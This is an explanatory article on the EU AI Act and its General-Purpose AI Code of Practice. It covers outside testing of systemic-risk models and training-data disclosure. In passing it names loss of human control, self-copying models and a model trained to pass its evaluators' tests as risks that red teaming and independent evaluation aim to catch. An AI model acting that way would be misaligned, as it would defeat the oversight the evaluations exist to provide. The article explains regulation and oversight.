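# Third-party testing and training-data disclosure in the EU code of practice for AI models: do voluntary duties go beyond the AI Act?

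## What the AI Act says, and what a code of practice is

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. As a regulation, it binds companies directly, without national laws to implement it. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Most of it covers particular uses of AI, such as hiring, machinery or border control. A shorter part, Chapter V, covers the large models that many AI products for such uses run on, and the companies that supply those models. These companies have had duties under Chapter V since 2 August 2025. The AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), supervises them.

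Chapter V is brief and general. A group of independent experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to add detail, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and companies that sign, called signatories, use the code to show that they comply with the Act. Most of the dispute over the code is about testing of models by people outside the company and disclosure of training data. Companies and trade groups object that, on both, the code requires things that the Act does not. The drafters and the Commission answer that the duties follow from the Act, while rightsholders and some legislators think the code requires too little. Much of the disagreement depends on the exact wording of a few phrases in the Act.

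### Which models the rules cover

The AI Act distinguishes a model from a system. Under recital 97, in the official text from the Council of the European Union, a model becomes an AI system once somebody adds further components, such as a user interface. (A recital is an explanatory paragraph placed before the articles of an EU law. It guides interpretation but creates no duty by itself.) To count as "general-purpose" under Article 3(63), which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces, a model must be "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" and fit for use in many products. Large language models are the obvious example. Recital 98 gives a rough guide to size. A model with at least a billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, should count if its developer trained it on a large amount of data by self-supervision, meaning without hand-made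 labels.

The duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The definitions and scope in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) show that the duties apply whether or not the provider charges for the model, and whether it is based inside or outside the EU.

The AI Act places extra duties on providers of models that pose "systemic risk". A European Commission question-and-answer page describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact. Recital 110 gives a broad and deliberately open-ended list of examples: help with chemical or biological weapons, offensive hacking, loss of human control, models that copy themselves, and disinformation on a scale that threatens democratic processes.

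To identify models this capable, the legislators wanted a measure that a company can calculate in advance, and they chose computation. Article 51(2), which the law firm Taylor Wessing quotes in its guide to providers' obligations, sets the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that a computer performs during training. Pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data all count towards the total. A single chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need 10^25 / 10^15 = 10^10 seconds, a little over 300 years, to reach the threshold. Ten thousand such chips running at full speed would need about twelve days.

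A model that meets the threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its provider must notify the AI Office within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can argue at that point that the model exceptionally poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It can amend the threshold through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, as algorithms and hardware improve.

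### What the Act requires on testing

Article 55(1) lists the extra duties for models with systemic risk in four points. Points (c) and (d) cover serious incidents and cybersecurity. The dispute over outside testing concerns points (a) and (b).

Point (a) requires providers to "perform model evaluation in accordance with standardised protocols and tools" that reflect "the state of the art". This includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model". Adversarial testing, or red teaming, means deliberately trying to make a model do something harmful, to find the weakness before somebody else does. Point (b) requires providers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources".

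Neither point specifies who should do the testing, and neither uses the words "independent" or "external". Both words appear in recital 114, which restates the duty and adds that providers should carry it out "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing".

That phrase can be read in more than one way. The "or" suggests that providers have a choice, so one that tests thoroughly with its own staff has done what the law requires. "As appropriate" weakly suggests otherwise, because if external testing is sometimes the appropriate kind, a provider cannot always decide by preference alone. But the recital does not indicate when external testing would be appropriate, and in any case a recital cannot create an obligation that the article lacks.

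Annex XI of the Act, which lists what a provider's technical documentation must contain, is similarly loose. For models with systemic risk, the documentation must describe the evaluation strategies and results and, "where applicable", the measures taken for "internal and/or external adversarial testing". The authorities are therefore entitled to learn whether outsiders tested a model and how, but a provider that used no outside testers could still complete the documentation truthfully.

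The Act does provide for outside assessment elsewhere. For high-risk AI systems, a separate category based on use, it relies on "notified bodies", independent organisations with official authority to check whether a system conforms. Even for these systems, the role of outside assessors is limited. Recital 125 explains that, outside systems related to products, providers should as a general rule assess their own systems at first, with an exception for biometrics, because certifiers still lack experience with the risks involved. Under recital 164, the AI Office may also bring in independent experts when it evaluates a general-purpose model itself. Article 55 does not require an outside assessor, although the Act's drafters evidently knew how to require one.

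Article 55 never mentions independent testers, which supports the objectors but does not settle the question. The article ties evaluation to the state of the art, which changes over time. If competent practice in testing advanced models now includes independent testers, a provider that does without them may fall short of the article.

### What the Act requires on training data

The text is more explicit here, but it creates several documents for different readers, and people on both sides of the dispute sometimes confuse them.

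Article 53(1)(d) (consolidated version, European Commission's *Article 53* page) requires every provider of a general-purpose model to make one document public, "a sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training". The provider must follow a template from the AI Office. The duty also covers open-source models because, according to Recital 104, releasing a model's weights (its parameters) reveals little about the data behind it or how the developer dealt with copyright.

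Recital 107 is the Act's only guidance on what makes a summary "sufficiently detailed". The summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". It should help copyright holders and others with a legitimate interest to use and enforce the rights that EU law gives them. A provider could, for instance, name the main collections it used, such as large databases or archives, and describe its other sources in narrative form. The summary is subject to "the need to protect trade secrets and confidential business information". Under recital 108, the AI Office should check that the provider has published a summary, but should not carry out a "work-by-work assessment" of the training data for copyright compliance.

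These aims are in tension. A novelist who wants to enforce her rights needs to know whether a particular book was in the data, but a summary that names only the main collections may not tell her. The legislators clearly wanted to serve both creators and companies, and they left the exact balance to whoever would write the template.

The other documents are confidential. Under Article 53(1)(a), a provider must keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office and the national authorities on request. Annex XI sets the minimum contents, which include much more detail about data than the public summary: the type and provenance of the data, how the provider obtained, selected, cleaned and filtered it, the number of data points, and the methods used to detect unsuitable sources and identifiable biases. The annex also covers computing resources and energy consumption. Under Article 53(1)(b)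 and Annex XII, companies that build products on the model receive a less detailed version, enough to understand its capabilities and limits. Providers of open-source models are exempt from both duties unless the model poses systemic risk. Article 53(7) applies the Act's confidentiality rules to whatever the authorities obtain, including trade secrets.

"Detailed disclosure of training data" can therefore mean either the detailed account given to regulators, who must keep it confidential, or the summary given to the public. A reasonable objection to publishing a full inventory of datasets has much less force against a file that an official may ask to see. Article 53(1)(c) also requires providers to put in place a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including reservations by which rightsholders refuse text and data mining.

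### What a code of practice is, and what signing gives a provider

Article 56 is the legal basis for the code. It requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes of practice, which should cover at least the obligations in Articles 53 and 55. The topics it lists include the level of detail in the training-data summary and the measures for assessing and managing systemic risk. This list gives the code's defenders some support, since it shows that the legislators expected a code to address how providers assess risk, but it does not specify how detailed a code may be.

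The resulting code has three chapters. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the transparency chapter covers the documentation duties in Article 53(1)(a) and (b), mainly through a standard Model Documentation Form. The copyright chapter covers the copyright policy in point (c). The safety and security chapter covers Article 55 and contains the commitments on independent external evaluators. None of the chapters covers the public summary under point (d). The Act itself requires that summary, and the Commission has a separate template for it, so a company that refuses to sign the code still has to publish one.

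Articles 53(4) and 55(2) allow providers to "rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than other routes. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect less regulatory scrutiny and smaller fines. The Act provides a basis for smaller fines, since Article 101 requires the Commission to take account of commitments made in a code when it sets a fine.

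Signing the code does not give a company a presumption of conformity. In EU product law, this presumption means that a company following a harmonised standard counts as compliant, to the extent the standard covers the obligation, and an authority that disagrees has to show why. Adherence to a code is evidence of compliance, probably good evidence, but the Commission may still find that a signatory has broken the law. The copyright chapter offers even less protection, because following it does not establish compliance with copyright law, which is for the courts to decide.

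Declining to sign the code does not breach the Act, but a provider that declines must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission". The Act does not specify what those means might be, so a non-signatory has more freedom but less certainty about whether it complies. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026, so a non-signatory whose means are judged inadequate could be fined.

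The Act has been amended since the code appeared, but Articles 51 to 55 and Annex XI read as they did in 2024. The amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, is the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It dates from 8 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July. Among many other changes, it postpones the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 and bans AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images. Only one of its 43 numbered amendments affects Chapter V.

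The one change is to Article 56(6). Previously the Commission could approve a code by an implementing act, a binding decision, and give it "a general validity within the Union". That power, now removed, was the closest the Act came to letting a code be extended beyond its signatories. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55 and publishes its assessment. In doing so, it takes "utmost account" of the opinion of the AI Board, on which the member states sit. According to Recital 41 of the amending law, formal approval is not strictly necessary because codes "have limited legal effect, and in particular do not grant a presumption of conformity". The Commission can still set common rules of its own if it finds a code inadequate.

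The redrafting left some inconsistencies. Articles 53(4) and 55(2) still refer to "an approved code of practice", although no approval procedure remains. The recital says that providers may rely on a code the Commission has assessed as adequate, but it cites Article 54(2), apparently a mistake for Article 55(2), since Article 54 is about the representatives whom foreign providers appoint in the EU. These inconsistencies are unlikely to matter much to signatories. But the changes show that legislators reconsidered the status of codes in 2026 and chose to describe it modestly, which weakens the view that the code is effectively law. The same passage gives objectors only limited support, because if the code has so little legal force, it also has little power to impose new duties.

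### Who wrote the code, and who signed it

The AI Office organised the drafting, which began in autumn 2024, and independent chairs and vice-chairs wrote the text. There were 13 of them, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security in EU's AI* (2025). Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and rightsholders' groups commented during the process, and the chairs issued three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. The code was due under the Act by 2 May 2025, but the final text came out on 10 July, just over three weeks before the duties began to apply. The Commission and the AI Board then confirmed it as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance.

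On 1 August 2025 the Commission named the first signatories, about 26 according to Euronews (2025). The list on the European Commission's site had 28 full signatories in April 2026 and 21 on 9 September 2026, after eight small organisations left and one joined. The large developers stayed. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI are all on the September list, as are smaller European firms such as Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs and Pleias. The safety and security chapter is relevant only to what the European Commission describes as "the small number of providers of the most advanced models", so the code's reach on third-party testing depends more on which of those providers sign than on the total number of signatories.

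xAI, the developer of the Grok models, signed the safety and security chapter alone. It must therefore show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. It accused the code of "overreach", as TechInformed reported, and yet the chapter it accepted is the one with the commitments on outside testing. Whatever xAI's reasons were, its example sits badly with the idea that objectors to the code all object to the same thing.

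Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote on 18 July 2025 that the code brought legal uncertainties and "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as quoted in TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook*. Meta must still comply with the Act. No Chinese company was among the first signatories. According to Bertuzzi, the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. That charge fits poorly with Meta's refusal, but it does reflect how much less comfortable complying without the code may be.

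### The two duties side by side

| Duty | In the Act | In the code or template | In the objectors' account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing of models with systemic risk | Providers must evaluate the model to the state of the art and document adversarial testing (Article 55(1)(a)), and must assess and mitigate systemic risks (Article 55(1)(b)). Recital 114 allows for "internal or independent external testing", "as appropriate". | Signatories bring in independent external evaluators in addition to their own testers, with exceptions, including one for similarly safe models. They also give such evaluators free access to the model after release. | The code turns an option into a duty. Meta: "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Companies and trade groups add that providers cannot do this at scale. |
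| Disclosure of training data | Every provider must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" (Article 53(1)(d)), comprehensive "instead of technically detailed" (recital 107). A fuller account goes to the authorities on request (Article 53(1)(a) and Annex XI). | The Commission's template sets the form of the public summary, for signatories and non-signatories alike. The code's Model Documentation Form records the source, type, scope, volume and curation of the data, for regulators and in part for companies that build on the model. | The detail goes past what the Act states and puts trade secrets at risk. xAI, which declined the transparency and copyright chapters: "overreach". |

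## What the code asks for on independent testing

Article 55 of the AI Act does not specify who should test a model, but the code's safety and security chapter largely does for companies that sign it. Appendix 3.5 requires these companies to have outsiders test a model before its release, and the similarly numbered Measure 3.5 requires them to give outsiders access afterwards. The chairs who wrote the chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have models with systemic risk.

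### Outside evaluation before release

Under Appendix 3.5 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories "will ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". These evaluations must be "in addition to internal model evaluations", so neither kind can replace the other. Much of the objectors' complaint is that the code requires both kinds of testing, while recital 114 of the AI Act joins them with "or".

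The duty applies to each systemic risk separately. Every signatory must look for other systemic risks as well as assess these four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. Evaluators need expertise in the risk they test for, so a team of biologists cannot test for cyberattack risks, although one organisation with both biologists and hackers could cover both areas.

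Appendix 3 governs the evaluations in the chapter's "full risk assessment", which a provider must complete before putting a model on the market. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, notes in its guide to the chapter that a significant update also triggers the assessment. The provider must also repeat it if there is good reason to think its earlier case for safety no longer holds. Even without these triggers, a provider normally has to reassess its most capable models every six months. It need not repeat work that is still valid, so outside testers would not always start from scratch. Between full assessments, lighter checks such as automated tests are enough, and these need not involve outsiders.

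The provider decides whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria it sets itself, and outside evaluators cannot veto the decision. The provider explains the decision to the AI Office in a Model Report, which must state whether and how outside evaluators influenced it and why the provider chose those evaluators. The provider must also attach any available reports from the evaluators, subject to confidentiality, and the evaluators keep control over publication. This falls short of certification, in which an outside body must approve a product before anyone can sell it.

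A provider can do without outside evaluators only if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, or if it cannot appoint anyone adequately qualified despite "early search efforts" and prompt notice to the evaluators it has identified. The appendix gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of such efforts.

A provider whose search fails must still take into account the extra uncertainty of having no outside evaluation when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The chapter already requires a safety margin in that decision, so the margin should presumably be wider, though the chapter does not specify by how much. The provider must also justify its use of the exemption in the Model Report. These requirements constrain the provider only weakly, because it makes the first judgement about who is qualified and the 20-day call is only an example. A half-hearted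 search would probably pass unless the AI Office read the justification closely.

### When a model counts as similarly safe

The exemption for similarly safe models depends on a comparison with a "safe reference model", which Appendix 2 defines. The reference model must either have been on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025 or have completed the full risk assessment, with its risks found acceptable and its Model Report delivered to the AI Office. The provider must also know the reference model well, which Appendix 2 presumes if the provider developed that model or has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the model's parameters. There must be no other reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

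A new model is similarly safe, with regard to a particular risk, if it meets three conditions:

1. The provider foresees no materially different way in which the new model could bring the risk about.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on lightweight benchmarks of general capability and of capabilities relevant to the risk. The provider may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
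3. The provider knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could reasonably be expected to raise the risk materially, and has no other reason to think the risk has grown.

These conditions suit a smaller or cheaper version of an existing model. A provider's most capable model yet will usually fail the benchmark condition. A competitor's model will seldom work as the reference, because outsiders rarely have enough information about it. According to the chapter's glossary, the comparison is between single versions, so an upgraded version can lose the previous version's exemption.

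The definition has some weaknesses. A model released before July 2025 can serve as the reference even if no outsider tested it. It also seems possible for an exempt model to become the reference for the next one, once it has completed the rest of the assessment. Each comparison allows minor increases in capability, so capability could increase greatly over several models without any outside evaluation. Providers must allow a safety margin for measurement error and missing information, which should help, but they apply that margin themselves. If a reference model later loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

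### What evaluators receive, and who qualifies

Appendix 3.5 gives outside evaluators the resources that Appendix 3.4 describes for model evaluation teams in general. On paper, outsiders should therefore be able to work under much the same conditions as the company's own staff.

The most contentious of these resources is access to the model. Appendix 3.4 lists, "as appropriate":

- activations, the numbers inside the model as it processes an input;
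- gradients, which show how changes to the model's parameters would affect its output;
- logits, the raw scores from which the model selects its next word;
- chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers;
- the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a "helpful-only" version that does not refuse harmful requests.

The last item is very important when testing for dangerous capabilities. If a model refuses every question about pathogens, a tester learns that the refusals work, but not what the model could do for someone who got around them.

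Evaluators should also receive relevant information, including the system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation), earlier test results and, where appropriate, training data. They need enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and engineering support to find bugs or refusals that would make the model look weaker than it is. Appendix 3.4 gives at least 20 business days as an example of a suitable period, for most risks and methods, to design or adapt the tests, debug and run them, and analyse the results. A shorter period would not automatically breach the code, but a provider would need a good reason for it.

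The code does not make clear how much access a provider must give. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group that rates AI companies on safety, includes activations and gradients in its summary of what outside evaluators should receive. But Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, object that the code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. The objection is fair, because the glossary defines "appropriate" only as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. That rules out a choice based on convenience alone, but it does not help anyone decide whether a team studying manipulation needs gradients. Providers may also weigh the security risks of deeper access. At a minimum, either the provider must describe the access and resources that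 evaluators received in its Model Report, or the evaluators must send that information to the AI Office themselves, so officials will be able to compare companies.

Outside evaluators qualify if they have significant expertise in the risk, are skilled at testing models, keep information secure, and agree to protect any commercial secrets they need to see. Appendix 3.4 also suggests credentials for evaluation teams: a PhD or equivalent experience, a recognised evaluation method of their own, or three years of relevant work. Any one is enough, and the list is only indicative.

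The code separately requires evaluators to be independent. They must have "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the provider and be free from its control when they reach their conclusions. The definition does not mention fees, but an ordinary fee presumably does not amount to dependence, since otherwise few professional evaluators could take the work. It is less clear whether a small firm that earned most of its income from one developer would count as independent.

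To protect the company, outsiders who could access a model's unreleased parameters must still undergo background checks. The provider may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of outside tests without express permission, which protects the evaluators and makes it harder to train a model to pass their tests. Small and medium-sized providers may ask the AI Office for support in meeting the duty.

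### Access after release

Measure 3.5 of the European Commission text, one of the chapter's rules on monitoring models already on the market, requires signatories to give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators "adequate free access" to the most capable version on the market with regard to the risk, its chains of thought, and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. "Free" most naturally means without charge. Signatories can provide access through an API (a connection that lets outside software send requests to the model), on their own premises or hardware, or by publishing the model's parameters.

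At this stage, the provider publishes criteria for applicants and gives access to those it selects, but does not have to commission any tests. It may give many researchers access to the public version and only a few, under tighter security, access to the version with the fewest safeguards. Similarly safe models are again exempt. A provider that released a model without outside testing because it could not find evaluators still has to offer access afterwards.

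Researchers who try to make a model misbehave can look a lot like customers who break its terms of use, and a company could close their accounts or sue them. Measure 3.5 therefore bars "legal or technical retaliation" against evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find. The protection has conditions. Evaluators must not intentionally:

- disrupt the model's availability without permission;
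- access or use confidential user data in violation of EU law;
- use their access for activities that pose a significant risk to public safety.

They must also refrain from using their findings as threats, and must follow the provider's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities.

To prevent providers from using that procedure to suppress results, the code lets them delay or block publication for no more than 30 business days, about six weeks, after they learn of the findings. They may delay longer only in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk. The exception is sensible for findings such as a working method of getting weapons instructions from a model, but "materially" is open to interpretation, and the measure names nobody to settle disputes. The protection also appears to cover only evaluators whom the provider has admitted, so a researcher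 who tests a model through an ordinary customer account could not safely rely on it.

Providers may use the evaluators' results only to assess and reduce systemic risk. They may not train models on test inputs or outputs without permission.

### How the duty changed from draft to draft

The rules did not become steadily stricter or looser from draft to draft. Under the first draft, which the European Commission published in November 2024, signatories would "ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office and suitable third parties. The draft listed no exemptions, but the measure as a whole applied only "as appropriate", and the drafters asked readers when outside assessment would be appropriate and when it might be unnecessary or even counterproductive. They evidently wanted a strong default but had not settled its limits. After release, signatories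 would "enable meaningful independent testing", again as appropriate.

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from December 2024, was much more specific and considerably looser. Signatories would commit to "having qualified external assessors conduct relevant parts of risk assessment", for certain risks only. A provider needed outside assessment if it could not show that its model added no risk beyond models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk itself. If it made a "good faith effort" but found no qualified assessor, it could rely on its own assessment and explain why.

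The chairs published their reasons alongside the text. Providers had told them that the field of outside assessors was still immature, and feared that the measure would in effect require approval before release. Other participants wanted mandatory testing. In response, the chairs defined when outside assessment was appropriate, and said this was in line with their interpretation of recital 114. They also clarified that a company need not agree with its assessors' recommendations or follow them.

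Under the December draft, a provider could compare its model with any model already on the EU market, including a competitor's, so a company that was only catching up with a rival might have avoided outside assessment. Two models counted as similar if most AI safety researchers would expect them to have very similar risk profiles. That would have been difficult to check without a survey, although providers could ask the AI Office if in doubt.

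In March 2025 the drafters made the default on outside testing firmer again. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) would commit signatories to "obtaining independent external systemic risk assessments" before release, unless "the model can be deemed sufficiently safe". After release, signatories would facilitate "exploratory" outside assessments. The draft also dropped the numerical performance indicators that had accompanied many of the December measures.

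The duty was still contested at the third draft. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, recommended that the code encourage rather than require outside assessment, and only if the model posed additional risk, the provider lacked expertise and qualified assessors were available. The paper also objected to PhD-style credentials and the emphasis on deep access. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025), a legal news summary, described the same draft as narrowing third-party evaluations, with a grace period until November 2025. The commitment's wording fits the industry paper's reading better.

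In *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, a position statement published by the think tank Interface, Soder and Oueslati (2025) wanted outside assessment by default. They proposed exempting only providers that found no qualified assessor in a four-week search. They compared relying on internal testing to letting companies write and grade their own exams.

The final text keeps the default from March. Its exemption for a failed search is very close to the one Soder and Oueslati had proposed, since 20 business days are four weeks. The text also keeps the exemption for similarly safe models, which they had not asked for. Appendix 3.5 has no grace period.

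The final duty is stricter than the December draft in most respects. Having a capable in-house team does not exempt a provider, and the provider must know the reference model in detail. The duty is looser in one respect, because a provider without the necessary expertise no longer needs outside testers if its model is similarly safe.

The drafters also narrowed what outsiders have to do. The March commitment covered "systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations", whereas Appendix 3.5 covers only model evaluations. Outsiders must test the model, but nobody outside the company has to review its analysis of how harm might occur or its reasons for going ahead, which are a large part of what an auditor would normally examine.

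The rules on access after release changed less, and few respondents had objected to them in the first draft. The December draft listed two possible indicators of compliance: outside evaluators get access within 30 days of a request, and they are free to publish after a 60-day notice period. The final text has no deadline for access, but it shortens the wait for publication to 30 business days and makes that limit part of the measure itself. It also states explicitly that evaluators should have access to the model version with the fewest safeguards.

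### A release calendar

Suppose that a provider has a model ready for testing on Monday 11 January 2027, and that it is more capable than anything the provider has released before. The provider's own evaluations will take 20 business days, until Friday 5 February. Without any outside testing, it could release the model on Monday 8 February at the earliest. (The dates ignore public holidays.)

If the provider opens a public call for evaluators only on 11 January, the call also closes on 5 February, and testing can then run from 8 February to 5 March. The search and the testing take 20 business days each, so the earliest release date is 8 March, eight weeks after the call opens. The process would probably take longer, because the provider would also need time to choose evaluators, agree contracts, complete background checks and set up secure access.

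But the provider can overlap these steps. The call could run during training, because a search does not require a finished model. Outside evaluators could then start on 11 January, alongside the internal teams, and finish on the same day as them. They could also evaluate different risks at the same time. Outside testing would then add work and expense but no delay. A provider that already has suitable evaluators under contract needs no public call, because the call matters only as evidence of a proper search if the provider later claims the exemption.

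| Situation | Search | Outside testing | Earliest release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search begins once the model is ready | 11 January to 5 February | 8 February to 5 March | 8 March |
| Search takes place during training | Complete before 11 January | 11 January to 5 February | 8 February |
| Search begins once the model is ready, but finds nobody qualified | 11 January to 5 February | None | 8 February |
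| Model is similarly safe for every risk | None | None | 8 February, or sooner if the internal work is lighter |

A provider that starts late therefore saves four weeks if its search fails, while one that starts early saves nothing. This awkward incentive makes the word "early" in the exemption important, and a call that opened only when the model was ready might not satisfy it.

Either exemption can apply to some risks and not others. If qualified evaluators answer the call for every risk except manipulation, the provider may skip outside testing only for manipulation. If the new model were more capable than its predecessor only at hacking, it would need outside evaluation for cyberattacks but might be exempt for the other three risks. If its general capability scores had risen more than slightly, it would probably lose the exemption for all four.

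The code also sets deadlines for documents. For a release on 8 March, the provider must have its safety framework, which describes how it manages systemic risk, confirmed by 22 February and within four weeks of notifying the Commission that the model meets the threshold for systemic risk. The Model Report is due by the day of release. The provider may deliver it up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it supplies an interim report with its reasons for going ahead. The risk assessment must still be complete before release.

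A provider could not avoid the schedule by calling the release an update. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, quotes the Commission's guidelines, which treat the provider's later development from the same large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. But if a deliberate change to that model makes a new Model Report necessary, the provider must complete the full assessment before the change reaches the market. Some earlier results may still be valid, but a materially stronger version will need outside evaluators again. A company that releases such versions every few weeks would do better to keep evaluators on standing contracts than to open a new call for them each time.

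## What must be disclosed about training data, and to whom

Under the AI Act and the code, providers give partial accounts of their training data to different audiences, but neither requires anyone to publish the data or an inventory of every work in it. The public gets a summary that follows the Commission's template. The AI Office can request a more technical description, which signatories record on the code's Model Documentation Form. The copyright chapter adds some information about web crawlers, the programs that collect pages from the internet. Under the safety and security chapter, outside evaluators can see some of the data itself.

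### The public summary

The European Commission published its template for the training-data summary on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty to use it took effect. The Commission's *General FAQ* calls the template the "sole guidance" for writing the summary.

Under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the summary must cover all data used in training, from pre-training to fine-tuning, whether or not copyright protects it. It need not cover material that a model retrieves while answering a question, such as pages found by a search tool, unless the model is also trained on it.

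The opening part is very general. The provider describes the types of content and the languages, gives the date of the latest data, and ticks one of three size ranges for each type of content. For text, the ranges are under 1 billion tokens (words or word fragments), 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. A collection at the top of the middle range is 10,000 times the size of one at the bottom.

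The main part goes through the sources of the data, with a different level of detail for each.

| Source | What the provider must state | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | The name of each large dataset and a link to it, with a general description of the rest | The names of smaller datasets and the size of any dataset |
| Data under commercial licence from rightsholders | Whether it has such licences, and for which kinds of content (text, images, audio, video) | The licensors, the works and the terms |
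| Other private datasets | The names of the main ones, if publicly known, with a general description of the rest | The names of datasets that are not publicly known |
| Websites it crawled, or had crawled for it | The crawlers' names, purposes and behaviour, the collection period, the types of site, and the top 10% of domain names | The other 90% of domain names, and all individual pages and works |
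| User data | Whether it trained on users' exchanges with its models or on data from its other services, with a general description of those services | The amount of data and any personal details |
| Synthetic data, made by AI models | The names of any general-purpose models on the market that produced it, and information about any other models used | The amount of data |
| Anything else, such as books the provider scanned itself | A description in prose | Individual works |

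A public dataset counts as "large" if it makes up more than 3% of the data from all public datasets used for any one kind of content. With 10 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold would be 300 billion tokens. At most 33 datasets can exceed the threshold for each kind of content, so the list will be short.

Licensed data needs the least detail because the rightsholders already know about their own contracts. The rules on synthetic data are stricter because a provider could otherwise use it to hide a source. For example, the provider could train an unreleased model on scraped books, use that model to generate new text, and report only the new text. The provider must therefore describe the unreleased model's training data in general terms, if it knows what the data was and rightsholders need the information.

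The 10% figure for crawled websites is a share of the domains, not of the content. The provider ranks the domains by how much content it took from each and lists the top tenth. Small and medium-sized firms list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower, so the 1,000-domain cap shortens the list for any such firm that crawled more than 20,000 domains. The list must also be representative across kinds of content, which should stop a few video sites from crowding out everything else.

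The domain list covers only crawling by the provider or on its behalf. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, counts as a public dataset, so a provider that took all its web text from there would link to the archive and name no domains. Readers could look through the archive, but they would learn only the provider's general approach to selecting pages from it.

Because the summary is public, the European Commission limited the required detail to protect trade secrets. Providers do not have to disclose the exact mix of sources or identify individual works. The Commission says identifying individual works "would go beyond the requirement" in the Act to provide only a summary.

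The summary is due when the model reaches the EU market. If the provider later trains the model on more data, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027, so they are not yet in breach if those models lack a summary.

The maximum fine for a missing or incorrect summary is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* when the enforcement powers took effect.

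### The Model Documentation Form

The form is more technical than the public summary but hardly longer. In the European Commission's final text, the form has eight entries on data and specifies who may see each one.

| Entry | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of data (text, images, audio, video) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Provenance, by ticking categories such as web crawling or user data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
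| How the provider obtained and selected the data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Number of data points | To two significant figures | To one significant figure | No |
| Scope and main characteristics, such as subject, region and language | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cleaning and other processing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Methods for detecting unsuitable sources, such as illegal content | Yes | Yes | No |
| Methods for addressing identifiable biases | Yes | Yes | No |

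Five of the entries call for prose, each with a recommended length. These lengths total 1,400 words, about three pages, to describe data that may run to trillions of tokens. No entry requires the names of websites, datasets or works, so the confidential form contains less information about named sources than the public summary does.

Signatories keep the form up to date, in this format or another, and retain old versions for ten years after the model reaches the market. They do not file it with anyone. To see an entry, the AI Office must state its legal basis and purpose, and it may request only what is strictly necessary for its work at the time. National authorities must go through the AI Office. Article 78 of the Act requires officials to keep the information confidential and store it securely.

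Companies that build on the model should get their three entries without asking. They can also request further information they need to understand the model or comply with the Act. The provider should normally supply it within 14 days, but may still protect its trade secrets.

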